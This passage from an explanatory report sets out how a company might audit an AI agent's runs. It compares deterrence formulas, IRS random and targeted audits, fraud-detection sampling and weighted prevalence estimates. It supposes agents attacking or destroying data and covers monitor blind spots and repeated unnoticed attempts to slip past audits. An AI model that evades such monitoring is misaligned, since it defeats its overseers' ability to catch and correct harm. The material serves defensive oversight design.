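Audit probabilities should also depend on what an attacker can gain. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a benefits agency whose applicants may lie. A false claim is worth its payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. To hold a false claim's value down to u, the agency needs

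audit probability = (payment − u) / penalty

With a penalty of $10,000 and u = 0, deterring a false claim for $1,000 requires a 10% audit rate, and deterring one for $2,000 requires 20%. If the agency audited both at 10%, liars would claim $2,000. For the same reason, the company should audit runs that can read its customer database more often than runs that can only format text, even when their scores are equal.

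### Deterrence and irreversible harm

Suppose an attacker gains G by escaping an audit and loses R when caught. An attacker who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to attack if pR is at least (1 − p)G, where p is the probability of getting caught. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, write the condition as

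p ≥ G / (G + R)

This is the ticket inspector's rule, except that the penalty now includes the gain that a caught attacker forfeits. The sanction R must be at least 9 times the gain at a 10% audit rate, 19 times at 5%, and 499 times at the company's floor of 0.2%. At that floor, an attack of 500 runs has a 63% chance of at least one audit, so a sanction of about 0.6 times the gain is enough.

These figures change drastically if someone can try again unnoticed. With five hidden, independent attempts at a 10% audit rate, a cheat who needs only one success fails only if all five are caught. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the sanction would then have to be 99,999 times the gain. Anyone who can freely open new accounts is in nearly the same position.

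People also differ in how much they have to lose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that a single audit rate p deters only those whose loss when caught is at least the gain divided by p. It also proves that deterring everyone is optimal only if audits cost nothing, because those with the least to lose need the highest audit rate. A business customer with a long contract may be easy to deter, but someone using a stolen account loses almost nothing. No penalty can deter an agent that destroys files by mistake.

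The condition is poorly suited to a single irreversible harm because it compares the attacker's gain with the attacker's penalty and leaves out the victims' loss. It requires an audit rate of 98% for an attacker who values success at 50 times the worst available penalty. In Avenhaus's model of inspections during a treaty period, the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time before detection, but an audit the next morning can't restore data that an agent has already destroyed. The company also can't learn the right audit rate from experience if the first failure is the one it needed to prevent.

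It makes more sense to audit every irreversible action before it goes ahead. If 300 of the 100,000 runs include a request to delete data that has no backup, reviewers should check all 300 before the deletions happen, which leaves 700 audits to divide between high-scoring runs and random draws. This works only if the company can identify such actions without relying on the suspicion score.

### Tax audits

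Tax authorities have long mixed audits of suspicious returns with random ones. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) compared rules for choosing which returns to audit, using nine years of random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Because the IRS had audited all these returns, the researchers could see what any rule would have found. In each simulated year, a rule selected 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results became available a year later. Each rule also had to estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers.

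| Selection rule | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 9% |
| Mostly highest, some random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 8% |
| Random, weighted by risk (version 1) | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31% |
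| Random, weighted by risk (version 2) | $40.5 million | 38% | 0.6% | 25% |

The weighted rules sort returns into groups by predicted risk, pick a group at random with higher-risk groups more likely to be chosen, then draw a return at random from that group. Since every return has a known chance of selection, the researchers could correct for the unequal chances. The fourth column shows the average error over 20 repetitions, and the fifth shows the standard deviation across them.

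Choosing audits by score found more than three times as much unpaid tax as choosing them at random. Adding some randomness reduced that amount only slightly, and the four scored rules had yields too close for the test to distinguish. But the rule that always audited the taxpayers with the highest predictions gave biased estimates for taxpayers as a whole. The weighted rules removed nearly all of that bias, though any single estimate from them could still easily be off by a quarter.

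Even the second rule benefited from random audits, because every rule chose at random for the first two years. The larger difference from AI monitoring is that underpaying tax is common. Almost half of the random audits found at least $200, so each one gave the model useful information. At ten attacks per million runs, nearly every random audit would find no attack.

The IRS mixes random and targeted selection in its research audits. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how these audits fell from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that covered all individual taxpayers and were designed to pick up new kinds of error. It chose the other 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax owed by a large amount. Smaller samples give less information about particular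 groups. The research audits once included more than 2,500 claims for a tax credit for low-income workers, and now include fewer than 500 a year.

Scores need checking against audit results, because a plausible score may be useless. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that when the IRS used a model to choose tax-exempt organisations for audit, GAO found that high scores weren't associated with finding more errors. The model also did no better than earlier methods. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), from the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that the IRS had no process for checking whether three newer projects had improved selection. Those models learn from current tax returns without using past audit results. A company that audited only its top-scoring cases would have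 similar trouble checking its scores, since it would have no audited low-scoring cases for comparison.

### Insurance and card fraud

Insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious, then use the results to update their fraud model. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this can leave them with the wrong model. If the model initially rates a certain kind of claim as safe when it isn't, nobody investigates those claims and the error is never corrected. The paper recommends selecting claims at random, with probability proportional to each claim's predicted chance of fraud. A claim with a 2% prediction then still gets an occasional investigation, although one with a 40% prediction is 20 times as likely to get one.

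Some results on card fraud seem to contradict this. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a study in which investigating the transactions with the highest predicted risk gave high precision and taught the model the most. Card fraud is rare, so a random transaction is almost always genuine, and the model learns little from one more genuine example.

The two findings are compatible. Investigating high scores is an efficient way to learn about fraud that the model already partly recognises, but the insurers' problem is fraud it doesn't recognise. According to the insurance paper, a fair comparison on real claims would need a random sample of investigated claims, which insurers seldom have. So the theory behind exploration is sound, but there is little evidence from insurance on how much new fraud it would find.

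*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes ways to use part of an investigation budget for exploration. The simplest is to pick transactions at random, which wastes some effort on those the model already classifies with confidence. Another is to pick transactions it classifies with low confidence. This second method can miss unsampled attacks, because a monitor may give a new attack a low score with high confidence. Only a random draw gives every such attack a chance of being audited.

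### Estimating how common attacks are

A random audit has some value even if it finds nothing, because it adds a labelled harmless run. At 200 a day, the company would need two days to collect the 299 runs required for a 1% false-alarm target.

Random audits also put an upper bound on how common attacks are. If reviewers never err and 300 random audits find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of runs, by the same 3/n rule as for red-team misses. Small samples are enough to detect common problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people understand the AI-assisted research they contribute. If a quarter of contributions would fail this check, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. When failures are rarer, the paper recommends relying more on warning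 signs.

Attacks on the company are far rarer. A 1% limit allows 1,000 attacks a day among 100,000 runs, when the real number may be one. To show that there are fewer than ten attacks per million runs, reviewers would need to audit about 300,000 random runs and find no attacks, which would take more than four years at 200 audits a day.

Results from audits of high-scoring cases can't simply be averaged with results from random audits. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and reviewers audit every case above 0.5 but very few below it. If the true outcome equals the score, the true average is 0.5, but the audited cases average about 0.75. If the outcome is one minus the score, the true average is still 0.5, but the audited cases average about 0.25. Auditing more cases the same way won't reduce either error.

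The correction is to divide each result by that run's chance of an audit. If π(i) is the chance for run i, then

estimated share of attacks = (1/N) × Σ 1/π(i), summed over the attacks that reviewers found

An attack with a 1 in 500 chance of an audit counts as 500 attacks if reviewers find it and as none if they don't. On average it counts as one, so the estimate is unbiased. Every run must have some chance of an audit, because weighting can't correct for runs that reviewers never see.

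Suppose the company finds six attacks among its 800 highest scores and one in the random draw from the rest. The plain average, 7 out of 1,000, would give an estimate of 700 attacks among the 100,000 runs. The corrected estimate is 6 + 500 = 506, and almost all of it depends on the single attack found at random. If the 200 random audits had found nothing, the estimate would have been six, but that result would still be compatible with as many as 1,500 low-scoring attacks.

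Making the audit chance rise smoothly with the score can steady the estimate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, do this at Pinterest, a website for sharing pictures, to measure how often users see forbidden content. They select each item with a weight of

views × (risk score + a small constant)

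and then correct for the unequal chances. The constant gives items with very low scores some chance of selection. The system has run daily for more than a year, with a language model labelling the items at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Dobi and colleagues warn against making selection depend too strongly on the score, because a few items with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

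Labelling errors are a bigger problem for the company than for Pinterest. Let θ be the true share of attacks, c the share of attacks that reviewers recognise, and f the share of harmless runs that they wrongly call attacks. The share they report is then

cθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting f from the reported attack rate and dividing by c − f recovers θ, but only if the company knows f precisely enough. If there are ten attacks per million runs, c is 90% and f is 0.1%, reviewers would report about 1,009 attacks per million runs, and the company would need to know f to within about 0.001 percentage points. A second, more careful review of each reported attack is more practical, because there would be few reports to check.

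Missed attacks are harder to correct, since nobody rechecks a run that passed. The IRS estimates what its examiners miss by comparing the results of different examiners, and GAO reports that adjusting for these misses raised the estimate of underreported individual tax by about 92%. IRS officials said it was unclear whether the adjustment was too large or too small, and the method may miss errors that no examiner can detect. Similarly, even auditing every run wouldn't reveal a new kind of attack if none of the company's reviewers could recognise it.

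Auditors must also sample from the runs whose outputs will be used. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) compares two models that pick promising designs. Audits of random candidates gave them nearly equal failure rates, 24.7% and 25.2%, but on the designs they picked, the rate was 0% for one model and 100% for the other. If the company's agent proposes many code changes and engineers use only a few, the company may learn little about the changes that reach customers by auditing a random sample of proposals.

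Outsiders may doubt that the draw was random, because a company that runs its own audits could redraw until the sample looked clean. Karamuk and colleagues consider a 10% audit of 1,000 items, ten of them bad. A single random draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time, but if the company secretly draws five samples and reports the cleanest, the chance of missing them all rises to 88%. They propose that the company first fix its list of records by publishing a coded fingerprint of each one, then draw the sample a few seconds later using random numbers from a public source. The company must also register each audit under a name agreed in advance, so that it can't prepare several lists and show only the one whose sample looks cleanest.
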